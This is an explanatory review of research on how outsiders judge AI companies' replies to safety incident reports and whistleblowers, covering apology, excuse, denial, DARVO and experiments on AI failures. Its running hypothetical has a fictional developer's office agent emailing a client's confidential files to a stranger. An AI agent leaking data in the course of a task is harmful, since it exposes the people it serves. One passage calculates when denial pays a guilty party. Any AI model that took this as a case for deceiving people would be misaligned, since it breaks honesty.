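# How third parties judge AI developers' responses to safety incident reports and whistleblowers

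## What is being judged and who judges it

AI developers are companies that build artificial-intelligence systems and sell access to them. An incident report tells people outside the company that a system caused or nearly caused harm, or that the developer's safety procedures failed. It may come from the developer, an outside researcher or an employee. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. "Reporter" here means anyone who reveals a failure, whether or not they are an insider, and not a journalist who writes about it.

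The developer then answers or stays silent. Its crisis response is what it says and does in public after the failure or accusation. Third parties are people who judge the dispute but are neither the developer nor the reporter. Bradford and Garrett (1995), in *The Effectiveness of Corporate Communicative Responses to Accusations of Unethical Behavior*, used the term for people who belong to neither the corporation nor the accusing side. With AI developers, it makes sense to include the company's other employees too, since they watch closely and can walk out over what they see.

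A third party usually has only an allegation and a reply to go on. The company holds the records that would settle the matter, such as system logs, test results, internal messages or a personnel file. Coombs (2008) divides crisis communication into crisis knowledge management, in which managers collect and analyse information, and stakeholder reaction management, which deals with how other people respond to the crisis. Outsiders mostly see the reaction management. The reporter's account can also be incomplete, since an engineer may have seen one alarming log but not the others that explain it.

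### Three questions

Observers often merge three questions that have separate answers:

- Occurrence: did the failure happen?
- Blame: if it did, was the company to blame for it?
- Conduct: did the company behave well once somebody had reported it?

A fictional developer, Corvane, sells an AI agent for office work. A former engineer tells a newspaper that the agent emailed a client's confidential files to a stranger, and that managers had ignored a warning about the fault. If the logs show that no files went out, the engineer was wrong about the leak, but Corvane may still have behaved badly, for instance by sacking the engineer for raising an honest worry. If the files did go out through a fault that nobody could have foreseen, and Corvane told the client within the hour, then the failure was real, but Corvane deserves little blame for it and responded well.

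Conduct includes how the company treats the reporter as well as what it says publicly. Retaliation means harming someone because they reported, such as by firing, demoting, suing or publicly discrediting them. A company that retaliates rarely admits it and may offer a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one. Outsiders without access to personnel files have little evidence to test that reason against.

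People can judge whether an incident occurred separately from who is to blame when they are given the facts. Bradford and Garrett wrote news stories in which a consumer group said an imaginary drug company's new medicine had made a young man ill. Some readers saw evidence that the drug had caused the illness but none that the company had control over the events. On a nine-point scale from uncertain to certain, these readers rated the drug's role in causing the illness at 6.77 and the company's control at 3.33. Readers who also saw evidence of control rated the company's control at 7.55.

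In real disputes the facts are seldom laid out this clearly, and people's answers to one question then affect their answers to another. *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation* (Alicke, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some fifty years of research and described influence in both directions. People blame someone more when they think that person caused the harm, and they also see a person as more of a cause when they already consider that person blameworthy. A reader who distrusts Corvane may therefore more readily believe that Corvane caused the leak. New facts can also change how people judge a company's response. A denial may sound reasonable at first, but Coombs warns in *State of Crisis Communication* that it makes the damage worse if the company later turns out to have had any responsibility.

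### How people assign blame

In psychology, attribution is how people explain why something happened and who was responsible. People blame an organisation more when they think it controlled the cause and could have prevented the harm, and less when they attribute the event to circumstances.

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out the reasoning in steps:

1. An observer notices an event that broke a norm.
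2. The observer asks whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, there may be anger or sadness, but blame has no target.
3. If somebody did, the observer asks whether they acted on purpose.
4. If they did, the observer looks at their reasons and blames them most when the reasons give no justification.
5. If they did not, the observer asks whether they should have prevented the event and whether they could have.

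Corvane presumably did not mean to leak its client's files, so the argument will be about the last step: whether it had a duty to check the agent before the trial, and whether a check could have caught the fault. The engineer's claim about an ignored warning matters so much because it is relevant to both questions.

Malle and colleagues also separate blame from the judgement that something was wrong. A person can call an act wrong without explaining why, but blaming someone requires grounds, because blame is a public criticism and other people may ask what it is based on. A third party can be appalled by the leak and still lack grounds for blaming Corvane.

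People seem to judge an accused party partly by what it knew, even when its actions are the same. In three experiments described in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, participants rated an actor with relevant knowledge as more of a cause than an ignorant actor who had done the same thing. They could also more easily imagine ways the knowledgeable actor might have prevented the outcome. If this applies to companies, a developer with a large safety team that studies its own systems closely could draw more blame for a failure than a careless rival that never did, which would be a problem for anyone who wants developers to study their systems.

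The evidence only partly supports these steps. Mandel (2009), in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, examined whether judgements of causality, controllability and foreseeability predicted blame, and found that only ratings of causal impact did. The study covered a single case of negligence, but negligence is the charge AI developers are most likely to face.

Attribution also explains why companies respond. Bradford and Garrett drew on two older ideas. One is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute a bad act to the actor's character (greed, dishonesty) and overlook the circumstances. The other is the discounting principle, that observers rely less on character once they have another plausible explanation. A crisis response is an attempt to supply that explanation. Alicke and colleagues caution that the error is far from inevitable, though they agree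 that people, at least in Western cultures, tend to give circumstances little weight when they assign blame.

### The range of responses

A guide from the Institute for Public Relations lists thirteen ways to repair a reputation, ordered by how much each accommodates the victims, from attacking the accuser to a full apology. Several are variants of the excuse. A shorter list is enough for most purposes. The sentences below are invented, and all concern Corvane's files.

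| Response | What the company does | What Corvane might say |
|---|---|---|
| Full acknowledgement | Accepts the failure and the blame | "Our agent sent out a client's files. We had a warning, we ignored it, and we are sorry." |
| Acknowledgement without blame | Accepts the failure and leaves the blame open | "Our agent sent out a client's files. We are publishing the logs while we find out why." |
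| Excuse | Accepts the failure but plays down its own control | "The files did go out, but a supplier had changed a setting without telling us." |
| Justification | Accepts responsibility but disputes the standard | "The files went out, but they were old price lists, and nobody would normally call that a safety failure." |
| Denial | Says that the failure did not happen or was someone else's doing | "No client files left our systems." |
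| Attack | Turns on the person who reported | "This story comes from a poor engineer with a grudge." |
| Victim claim | Says that the company is the one harmed | "A former employee stole our documents, and our staff are paying for it." |

In Bradford and Garrett's model, a company can respond to an accusation with a denial, an excuse, a justification or a concession. A company that issues a denial disputes that the alleged act happened. With an excuse or a justification, it disputes that it is to blame, and in a justification it does so by arguing that its accusers are applying inappropriate standards. A concession is a full acknowledgement. None of these replies is dishonest in itself. In the model, each suits a different set of facts, and a company with evidence that it did not do what it is accused of should deny it.

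Benoit (1997) says that attacking an accuser is meant to reduce their credibility. That credibility can matter when an allegation rests on one person's word. But when there are logs, an accusing engineer's grudge doesn't change what they contain.

Real responses usually mix several types. In June 1992, after a California regulator alleged that Sears auto centres had carried out unnecessary repairs, the company's chief executive published an open letter to customers. Bradford and Garrett use this letter as their opening example. In it, the chief executive admitted that Sears's pay incentives had "inadvertently created an environment in which mistakes have occurred", which is part acknowledgement and part excuse. The chief executive also defended replacing worn parts before they fail, which is a justification. A third party could reasonably have accepted one part of the letter and rejected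 the other.

### DARVO

DARVO, short for "deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender", is a combination of responses in which the accused party denies the wrong, attacks the accuser and claims to be the one wronged. In *What is DARVO?*, the psychologist Jennifer Freyd traces the term to her 1997 article, which was mainly about how people respond to abuse by those they depend on. She defines DARVO as a reaction that wrongdoers, "particularly sexual offenders", may display when someone holds them to account. The 1997 article already mentions threats of lawsuits and attacks on "the whistle-blower's credibility". Freyd also describes institutional DARVO, such as when police charge rape victims with lying.

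The extension of DARVO to organisations has precedent but has been little tested. *Associations between defensive victim-blaming responses (DARVO), rape myth acceptance, and sexual harassment* (Harsey, Adams-Clark and Freyd, 2024) describes DARVO as primarily an interpersonal response that confuses and silences the victim and recruits observers to the perpetrator's side. The experiments on observers that it cites used a story about a sexual assault. The Center for Institutional Courage, which Freyd founded, called DARVO a tactic "often used by institutions" when it announced the study, but the study surveyed students and other individuals about their own behaviour.

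The wider literature has the same slant. The Center for Institutional Courage's *Tracking Research* (2026), a database of work on DARVO, held 74 items in August 2026. Sexual violence came up in 25 and domestic or partner violence in 21. Courts were the most common institutional setting, with 17 items, and the other settings it names (religious, medical, educational, government and media) had five or fewer each. It lists no category for companies. Fewer than five of the items were experiments.

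A company case may also differ. In an assault the accuser is normally the victim, but in a corporate dispute they are often different people. *Accounts, Excuses, and Apologies* (Benoit, 2024) gives the example of a campaign group that attacked the tobacco industry over harm to children. Corvane's victim is the client, and the engineer becomes one only if Corvane retaliates. If Corvane claimed to be the victim, it would therefore reverse the roles of accuser and accused, and might leave the client out altogether. The claim might also be true, since former employees do sometimes take documents and some allegations are false. Until someone has tested the pattern on companies, "DARVO" is best used to describe what a developer said, not to judge whether it was guilty.

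### Who judges, and what they can do

Third parties differ in what they can do about a developer and in how much they can find out.

- The public can believe the reporter or the company. Customers can also stop buying, and sometimes they organise a boycott. They see press coverage and official statements.
- Journalists decide which parts of the dispute other people hear about. They can look for documents and further witnesses, but cannot force anyone to talk.
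- Investors can put money in, hold on or sell.
- Other staff can resign, protest, or quietly conclude that reporting a problem is a bad idea. Some of them will have seen part of the evidence.
- Evaluators, the outside bodies that test AI systems or rate developers' safety practices, can investigate and publish. How deep they get depends largely on the access the developer grants.
- Lawmakers can hold hearings and change the law, and regulators can open investigations and impose penalties where the law lets them.
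- Courts can order a company to hand over records, hear witnesses under oath and award damages.

The bodies that can force the disclosure of records tend to be slow, and most people will have made up their minds long before a judge sees the logs. Benoit notes that an accusation can damage a reputation before any defence appears, and that some of the audience will disbelieve even a true claim of innocence. Audiences also want different things, so they rarely all judge a response the same way. A combative statement that reassures investors, for example, may persuade a safety researcher to leave.

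### Kinds of evidence

Much of the controlled evidence comes from vignette experiments. Researchers write several versions of a short story, randomly assign people to read one, and ask them to rate those involved. If two versions differ only in the company's reply, any difference in ratings beyond what chance would produce must come from the reply. The researchers also decide what happened in the story, which they can't do with real incidents.

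The drawback of this method is a lack of realism. Bradford and Garrett mailed their drug-company stories to 900 alumni and parents of students at one American university and got 340 usable answers, which left between 15 and 20 readers for each of the twenty versions. The main weaknesses, which they acknowledge, are that readers judged a single episode secondhand, from text alone, outside any natural setting, and with no history of earlier responses. The readers rated the company's image, but Bradford and Garrett left open whether a worse image would have reduced its sales.

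Case records (court files, official inquiries, press coverage) have the realism that vignettes lack. They cover whistleblowers in older industries as well as AI developers' own incidents and staff disputes. But they cannot show how people would have judged the same incident if the organization had responded differently. They also over-represent disputes that became public and were bitter enough to leave records. A developer that fixed the fault and thanked the engineer who reported it may never appear in them.

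Statutes, court rulings, company policies and published safety ratings show which criteria people use when their job is to judge developers. A reader can compare those criteria with what ordinary readers respond to in the experiments. It is harder to find out whether the professionals apply their criteria accurately, because checking would again require the company's records.

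## Experiments on admitting, excusing and denying a failure

Coombs's situational crisis communication theory is the best-known account of which response suits which failure. Coombs argues that the more responsible people hold an organisation for a crisis, the angrier they get with it and the worse they think of it, so its response should accept roughly as much responsibility as people already assign. The theory is advice for managers, but it also predicts how third parties will react. Researchers have tested those predictions for decades, mostly on readers of invented news stories.

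### Matching the response to the crisis

Coombs says that managers in any crisis should first give out "instructing information", which tells people how to protect themselves. They should also give "adjusting information", which explains what happened and how the organisation will prevent a repeat, and expresses concern for the victims. They should turn to the organisation's reputation only after this, by working out what type of crisis they are in. Schneider, Boman and Akin (2021) give the standard pairing in *The Amplified Crisis*: denial for a victim crisis, "diminishing" for an accident and "rebuilding" for a preventable crisis. Diminishing covers excuses and justifications, while rebuilding means a full acknowledgement, usually with an apology or compensation.

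| Crisis type | Typical cases | Responsibility people assign | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disaster, product tampering, false rumour | Very little | Denial |
| Accident | A product or machine fails for technical reasons | Little | Excuse or justification |
| Preventable | Human error, deliberate misconduct | A great deal | Full acknowledgement |

If an organisation has had a similar crisis before, or is known for treating people badly, Coombs expects the public to react to a victim crisis as if it were an accident, and to an accident as if it were preventable. A company could therefore offer an excuse for its first technical failure but should apologise for its second.

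Corvane's leak could go in any row, depending on its cause. If an intruder had tampered with the agent, Corvane would be a victim. The leak would be an accident if the agent had a fault that no reasonable test would catch, and preventable if staff had skipped a test that would have caught it. Coombs puts technical error and human error in different rows, but they are hard to separate with an AI system, because a model's bad output is a technical error and releasing the model without checking for that output is a human one.

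Coombs reports that a full apology for an accident did no more for an organisation's reputation than an excuse with adjusting information. An unnecessarily generous response can backfire, because people start to suspect the crisis was worse than they had thought.

Ma and Zhan (2016), in *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, pooled 35 investigations from 24 studies published between January 1990 and March 2015. An organisation's reputation had an average correlation of −.54 with the responsibility people assigned to it, but only .23 with its use of the matched response. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation each factor has in common with reputation, about 29% for responsibility and 5% for matching. The benefit of matching also varied with the type of crisis, the reputation scale, the sample and the choice of story. Coombs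 replied in *Reflections on a meta-analysis* that the findings help to show when the theory works and when managers have better options.

A later and larger experiment, reported in *Measuring a World in Crisis* (Page, 2018), found an even smaller effect. It gave 1,000 online participants a story about a potentially deadly fire in a building. The crisis was either a rumour or the result of the organisation's misconduct, and the organisation either denied responsibility or apologised. Matching the response to the crisis explained 0.5% of the variation in reputation. It made no reliable difference to how responsible people held the organisation, which is a difficulty for a theory that relies mainly on responsibility. Instructing information explained 13.7% of the variation in reputation. Page adds that Coombs has already conceded that response strategies will never have a large effect.

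An experiment about a fire may overstate the value of instructing information, which tells people how to stay safe, because anyone reading about a fire wants to know that. But people affected by a data leak also need to act, for example by changing passwords or warning their own customers. Corvane would probably gain more by telling its client exactly which files leaked than by finding the ideal degree of apology. What people believe caused a failure seems to matter far more to them than whether the company chose the textbook response.

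### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

Coombs sorts failures by how much control the organisation had. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, sorted them by whether they cast doubt on the accused party's skill or honesty. In their first experiment, 200 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a video interview in which a recruiter raised a complaint from the applicant's last employer that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. In one version she had not known the tax rules well enough, and in the other she had done it on purpose. Nobody in the video had any proof, and the applicant either admitted it with an apology and a promise not to repeat it, or denied it and blamed office politics.

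In a pilot study with 71 other students, the applicant's integrity rating fell from 5.11 to 2.14 on a seven-point scale when the recruiter mentioned deliberate misfiling, before she had replied. A charge of ignorance also lowered it, from 5.32 to 3.51. Kim and colleagues compared the pilot with the main experiment and judged that both replies repaired some of the lost trust but generally not all of it.

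Their second experiment used the same videos with 444 students, who then read a state accountancy board's ruling that either found the applicant guilty or cleared her. The table gives the average integrity rating in each condition, with willingness to hire her in brackets, both out of seven. The "no ruling" figures come from the first experiment.

| Allegation | Reply | No ruling | Found guilty | Cleared |
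|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 (4.56) | 4.60 (4.21) | 5.34 (5.20) |
| Did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 (4.22) | 2.62 (2.85) | 5.07 (5.31) |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 2.73 (3.57) | 2.63 (4.07) | 3.39 (4.38) |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 4.39 (4.45) | 2.72 (2.82) | 5.30 (5.67) |

With no ruling, an apology worked better than a denial for ignorance, and a denial worked better for dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain this by how people judge skill and honesty. People treat one excellent performance as good evidence of skill, because an incompetent person couldn't have managed it, but one poor performance proves little to them, because skilled people have bad days. An honest act also proves little, because dishonest people behave honestly most of the time, but people take a single act of cheating as strong evidence of dishonesty because they assume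 that only a dishonest person would ever cheat. An apology both admits guilt and promises improvement. After a lapse of skill, the admission does little harm and observers believe the promise. After a lapse of honesty, observers take the admission as proof that the speaker is dishonest and give the promise very little weight.

The board's ruling had a large effect and usually hurt applicants whose earlier answer it contradicted. An applicant who had denied being ignorant of the rules and was then found guilty scored 2.62 for integrity, two points below one who had apologised. An innocent applicant who had apologised for cheating scored 3.39, against 5.30 for one who had denied it. The innocent applicant's lower score may be fair, since an apology for something you never did is also untrue, but it should worry anyone who tells companies to apologise before they investigate.

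The exception is the guilty applicant who lied about cheating, whose integrity score (2.72) was no worse than that of the applicant who had confessed from the start (2.63). Kim and colleagues call it irrational to penalise false denials so little, and suggest that managers create stronger incentives for honesty. But students in their study were much less willing to hire the exposed liar (2.82) than the guilty applicant who had apologised (4.07).

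In those hiring figures, a denial scores 0.88 points higher than an apology while the charge of cheating remains unproven, but 1.25 points lower if proof of guilt then arrives. A guilty person therefore does better by lying as long as the chance of exposure is below roughly 41%. The two experiments used different students, so the exact threshold is unreliable. But denial plausibly does work better when exposure is unlikely, and a company that holds all the logs may well put its chance of exposure below that threshold.

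### One failure, two descriptions

The tax return was the same in every version. When the applicant apologised for it, students rated her integrity at 5.32 if they had heard that she didn't know the rules and 2.73 if they had heard that she had broken them on purpose. It is reasonable to judge intentional acts more harshly, but the students had only hearsay about her intentions, so whether her apology helped her depended on that hearsay.

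An AI incident can often be described as either a failure of competence or a failure of integrity. Suppose that Corvane's logs contain a warning that nobody acted on. Corvane can say that a tired engineer misread the alert, which is a failure of competence. The former engineer can say that managers understood the alert and released the agent anyway, which is a failure of integrity. Both accounts fit the log entry. An apology will probably help Corvane if readers accept its account. If they accept the engineer's, the same apology will sound as if Corvane is admitting part of the charge and evading the rest.

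Before anyone has established the facts, a developer gains by calling a failure a bug, and a reporter who wants action gains by calling it a cover-up. Observers would do better to wait to judge the developer's reply until they know who had read the warning and when. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about managers, whose choice between these two kinds of description of a person's failure in effect determines whether they will trust that person again.

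Their applicant was an individual, though, and people may think about companies differently. Fuoli et al. tested the question in company crises in *Denial outperforms apology* and found that denial worked better than apology.

### A whistleblower at an investment firm

Two more recent experiments suggest the opposite. In *Green signals, red flags*, Cinceoglu, Johann and colleagues (2026) studied greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look more environmentally responsible than it is. The participants were Swiss adults with some investing experience, recruited to resemble the population in age, gender and education. All read about a fictional asset manager, the Evergreen Investment Group, and its sustainable fund.

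In Study 1, 350 participants each read a LinkedIn-style post from an invented financial news outlet. A control group read neutral information about the fund. The others read an allegation from either a whistleblower (a leading manager with first-hand knowledge of internal documents) or a watchdog (an independent international group of experts). The allegation was either that Evergreen had described the fund too optimistically without backing it up ("cheap talk") or that it had deceived investors with false criteria or performance figures ("fraud"). Participants then rated Evergreen on six pairs of adjectives, such as incompetent–competent and not genuine–genuine, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a seven-point score for corporate image. Participants also decided how much of an imaginary 10,000 Swiss francs to put into the fund.

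| What participants read | Corporate image (1–7) | Share invested |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 4.77 | 28% |
| Watchdog alleges cheap talk | 4.26 | 19% |
| Whistleblower alleges cheap talk | 4.04 | 21% |
| Watchdog alleges fraud | 4.07 | 25% |
| Whistleblower alleges fraud | 3.67 | 14% |

The five versions together explained 12.5% of the variation in image (η² = .125). Among the four groups that read an allegation, image averaged 3.87 after an allegation of fraud and 4.15 after one of cheap talk (partial η² = .023). It averaged 3.86 when the accuser was a whistleblower and 4.16 when it was a watchdog (partial η² = .028). Who made the allegation therefore mattered about as much as whether it alleged fraud or cheap talk. The two effects added up, with no sign that a fraud allegation did disproportionately more damage when it came from a whistleblower. However, this whistleblower was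 a senior manager who had seen the documents, and a junior employee might have carried less weight.

Investment followed a different pattern. The conditions explained 4.8% of the variation. Neither the source nor the type of allegation had a reliable effect by itself, but their combination did (partial η² = .024). Participants put 14% of their money into the fund when a whistleblower alleged fraud, reliably less than when a watchdog alleged it (25%) or in the control group (28%).

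Study 2 had 362 new participants, who all read the most damaging allegation, the whistleblower's claim of fraud. One group then saw a "proactive" post from Evergreen that combined information, sympathy and an apology. Another saw a "defensive" post that denied the allegation, and a third saw no reply.

| Evergreen's reply | Corporate image (1–7) | Share invested |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 4.52 | 20% |
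| Defensive | 4.12 | 20% |
| None | 3.75 | 18% |

The reply explained 7.9% of the variation in image (η² = .079), and all three groups differed reliably from one another. The proactive post restored roughly three quarters of Evergreen's lost image, measured against the control group in Study 1, though that compares two different samples. People liked the apologetic company better, but the reply had no detectable effect on how much they invested (η² = .003, p = .577).

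Cinceoglu and colleagues suggest that a fictional firm lacks the publicity that moves real markets, and that many other things influence investment. The participants may also have been sensible, since an apology for fraud may make a company more likeable but gives an investor no reason to think that the fund is any better than the whistleblower said. Nobody told the participants whether the fraud had happened, so we can't conclude from the image scores that they were rewarding a truthful answer.

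The image result is harder to reconcile with Kim and colleagues. Fraud is clearly a failure of integrity, so their findings suggest denial should have worked better, but it scored 0.40 points lower. The image result agrees with a review of 110 studies, cited by Cinceoglu and colleagues, that ranked corrective action as the most effective response and denial as consistently the least effective. The conflict may come partly from what each team measured. Kim and colleagues asked about values and principles, while the image score mixes competence and friendliness with a single item on genuineness. A company can also do things that a job applicant can't, such as dismissing the people responsible or bringing in new oversight, so observers may find its promise to change more believable.

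The content of the posts may matter most, however. The proactive post contained information as well as an apology, while the defensive post only rejected the charge. In an experiment summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, 817 US adults were told that a campaign group had blamed a fictional pet-food company for contaminated food. The company denied responsibility, either briefly or with a detailed factual explanation, and in some versions an employee supported the denial on social media. The detailed denial harmed the company's reputation less than the brief one, and so did a denial with an employee's support. Some of the proactive post's advantage over denial may therefore have come from the information in it. Testing this would require comparing an apology and a denial that contain equally detailed facts.

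The employee's support also made readers think less of the accuser's message. This is a little worrying, because an employee who vouches for an employer online may be under pressure to do so or know nothing about the matter.

### Disclosing the failure first

In all of these experiments, somebody else revealed the failure. An organisation can also reveal its own failure before others do, with or without an apology. Researchers call this "stealing thunder". *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments on it with 1,573 Canadian and Spanish students. In the main one, 201 students read about a politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had accepted money from a banned donor. They rated the politician's trustworthiness at 4.75 out of nine when the politician revealed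 the donation, and at 3.76 when an oversight committee did.

The politician's rating rose further, to 5.63, when the statement explained why the politician was coming forward, or to 5.73 when it described how the team had found the donation. Both additions were about the confession and revealed nothing substantive about the donation, and including both was no better than including one. Across all six experiments, disclosing first had a reliable but small advantage, with a correlation of .13 for trustworthiness, .09 for credibility and .08 for expertise.

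Developers that publish their own incident reports could easily add such explanations, but the explanations in these experiments were flattering. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues raise the case of someone who confesses only because a junior employee has threatened to blow the whistle, and they do not claim that admitting this motive would help. Corvane might publish a frank incident report because a newspaper had called, and its readers would have no way of knowing about the call.

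Studies conflict on whether self-disclosure helps companies with good reputations or poor ones. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) found that it considerably reduced the damage for companies with a poor reputation and made no difference for companies with a good one. Beldad, Laar and Hegner (2018) tested 273 Dutch participants with stories about harmful products and moral failings, and found that self-disclosure by an organisation with a good reputation led to higher trust and stronger intentions to buy. These results are hard to reconcile, and it is too early to say whether a trusted or a distrusted developer has more to gain. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that self-disclosure worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. People who follow AI companies closely are often very aware of attempts to persuade them.

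These experiments compare disclosing a failure with having someone else expose it. They leave out the case where nobody ever finds out, which would presumably be best for the company's reputation. The experiments therefore support disclosing first when exposure is likely, but they give a selfish company no reason to reveal a failure it could keep hidden.

### Invented companies and real ones

Evergreen had no customers, critics or history, so its ratings are a poor guide to how people will respond to a company they already admire or detest. Experiments about a tax accountant, an investment fund and a politician also don't show whether people blame the maker of an AI product in the same way. Other researchers have tested that directly.

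Participants also saw one allegation and at most one reply, whereas in a real dispute the reporter answers back, other employees speak up and documents leak. Some participants in Study 2 saw no reply from Evergreen, but they weren't told that the company had refused to comment, so it's a stretch to conclude that a denial works better than refusing to answer journalists' questions.

*Crisis response strategy manipulation*, a systematic review followed by new tests, found that researchers have rarely checked whether the apologies and excuses they write for experiments match the theoretical definitions. Two experiments on "apology" may therefore have tested quite different statements, which could explain some of the disagreements above.

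Finally, participants gave their ratings within minutes, and the ratings had no consequences for them. Nobody knows whether Evergreen's 0.40-point advantage from apologising would have lasted until the following week. Many studies ask what people intend to do, but saying that you would stop buying from a company is easier than cancelling a contract with it. *The relationship between crisis response strategies and behavioral intentions* (2024) reviewed 33 studies that bear on such intentions. The timing of the evidence was also artificial, because Kim and colleagues' students learned whether the applicant was guilty almost as soon as she finished speaking.

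## Experiments in which the failing product is an AI system

Coombs classes a technical error as an accident, for which an excuse should be enough. On that view, a developer whose model malfunctions could expect some leniency. Experiments on AI failures partly support this, but participants were most lenient in experiments that used simpler software than AI developers sell today.

### An algorithm's mistake and an employee's

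Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, compared how people judge a company when an algorithm makes a mistake and when an employee does. In one experiment, 403 online participants read about HMS Investments, a fictional firm. Participants gave the firm an average rating of 4.55 when its clients had lost money because of a financial program's error, and 3.63 when a financial manager had made the error. Other participants, who read about no error, gave the firm similar ratings whether it relied on algorithms (5.55) or employees (5.31), so people were more forgiving of the algorithm's error and did not just prefer firms that use algorithms.

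The leniency also affected how much people donated. In another experiment, 157 participants could donate up to 150 cents of their pay to the World Health Organization through an electronics retailer, whose fundraising campaign had called Covid-19 "the Chinese Virus". They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

Srinivasan and Abi attribute this to agency, the perceived capacity to intend and to act. They showed 251 people a story about a recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler cars. Participants rated the agency of a faulty algorithm at 3.65 out of seven and that of careless employees at 4.87. They also held the algorithm less responsible for the harm (4.53 versus 5.11), which accounted for part of the difference in how they rated the brand. The algorithm's lower agency is a strange reason to forgive the company, though, because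 somebody at Fiat Chrysler chose the algorithm and decided how much to test it, and those decisions are still open to blame.

In four more experiments, the algorithm had a feature that makes software seem more human. The table shows average ratings of the company, where higher is better.

| Feature | Algorithm without it | Algorithm with it | Employee in the same role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human name ("Charles") | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
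| Machine learning | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| A subjective task (judging applicants' personalities) | 4.46 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Interaction with the customer | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.48 |

Only the subjective task reversed the original result. A university that wrongly turned away Asian American applicants got a lower rating when an algorithm had misjudged their personalities than when its staff had. With the other three features, the company got about the same rating whether an algorithm or a human had made the error.

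These experiments predate ChatGPT, and their participants judged trading programs, Twitter timelines and cruise control. A current AI assistant often has a name, learns from data, talks to its users and advises them on matters of taste and judgement. Srinivasan and Abi did not test these four features together, but their results suggest that the makers of such assistants should not expect much leniency.

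Srinivasan and Abi also tested what a company should promise afterwards, with 368 people and the Fiat Chrysler story. After an algorithm's error, the brand scored 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision and 4.13 if it promised more supervision by managers. After a human error, it scored 4.15 with the technological promise and 4.63 with the managerial one. They advise marketers not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm fails. That may be good marketing, but the ratings don't measure which kind of supervision would prevent another failure.

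### Hexxa's recruiting tool

Choi (2024), in *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*, tested how a company should reply when its AI system fails. The 532 participants, all US residents, read a profile of a fictional company called Hexxa and rated the company. They then read a report that Hexxa's AI recruiting tool favoured men, followed by one of nine statements from the company, and rated Hexxa again. The scenario resembles a 2018 Reuters report that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool after it showed bias against women.

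In the denial, Hexxa said it had built the tool for research and never used it to assess applicants. In the excuse, it said outside data had introduced the bias unintentionally. In the apology, it said sorry, stopped using the tool and promised to bring in external experts. Each response had three versions, with no caring language, a little or a lot. In the caring passages, Hexxa mentioned sensitivity to harm and its relationships with the public.

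The table shows Hexxa's average reputation afterwards, with its relationship score in brackets, both out of seven. The relationship score includes whether participants trusted Hexxa and thought it listened to people like them.

| Response | No caring language | A little | A lot | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 3.81 (4.00) | 3.94 (3.92) | 3.78 (4.03) | 3.83 (3.99) |
| Excuse | 3.66 (3.66) | 4.36 (4.24) | 4.44 (4.42) | 4.15 (4.11) |
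| Apology | 4.28 (4.23) | 4.82 (4.67) | 5.93 (5.53) | 5.02 (4.82) |

Overall, the apology did clearly better than the excuse and the denial, which did not reliably differ from each other. Participants' willingness to recommend Hexxa followed the same pattern (4.61 for the apology, 3.50 for the excuse and 3.30 for the denial). Without caring language, however, the apology had no reliable advantage over the denial in reputation or relationship.

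The apology even raised Hexxa's reputation, from 4.03 before the story to 5.02 after it. A real company probably wouldn't become more popular by admitting that its software discriminated against women. Participants knew Hexxa only from a short profile, so the apology may have been the most impressive thing they had heard about it.

The effect of caring language is also hard to isolate. The most caring statements promised $2 million and a research partnership with the University of Pennsylvania, so participants may have been responding to the money. The plain excuse called AI mistakes about gender bias "small issues" that might happen from time to time, and Choi left this remark out of the caring versions. Hexxa's improvement from 3.66 to 4.36 may have come as much from removing an insulting sentence as from adding kind ones. Caring language did not help the denial, perhaps because a company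 that says it never used the tool sounds odd when it also promises to do right by "the victims".

In a later analysis, Choi found that the response mostly had no significant direct effect on reputation or willingness to recommend once the relationship score was taken into account. Choi concludes that a response works by improving the relationship. But participants gave all these ratings in one sitting, and the relationship and reputation scales both included questions about trust, so the analysis can't show that a better relationship came first and caused the other ratings to improve.

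According to PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis*, an earlier paper by Choi on the same scenario found no significant difference between apology and excuse, and Choi inferred that "the act of acknowledgment itself is vital". In the dissertation, however, the excuse did about as badly as the denial. Both papers found that an apology does better than a denial, but they differ on excuses, so the claim that any acknowledgement will do isn't reliable enough for a developer to depend on.

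Choi also told PR Daily's readers that denial might suit a company facing a false accusation. The experiment couldn't test this, because nobody told participants whether Hexxa had used the tool. It also didn't include a version in which human recruiters were biased, so it can't show whether people judge replies differently when AI is involved.

### Apologies spoken by the system

An AI system can also apologise for itself, and a separate field studies how people react. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed that field's research from 2020 to 2023. The systems studied included a robot barista, a home-support companion and a chatbot that handled customer complaints. In this research, the machine is the "offender" and usually apologises to the person using it, whereas Hexxa's apology came from a company and was addressed to the public.

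Harland and colleagues list twelve components of an apology. Some are only words, such as saying "sorry", accepting responsibility, giving an explanation and expressing regret. Others commit the speaker to action: reform (resolving not to repeat the offence), repair (offering to make up for it) and demonstration (carrying out both). A chatbot can easily produce the words, but its developer usually decides whether to retrain it or compensate anyone. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot that has taken a package to the wrong room says, "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again," but the people who maintain the robot would have to keep that promise.

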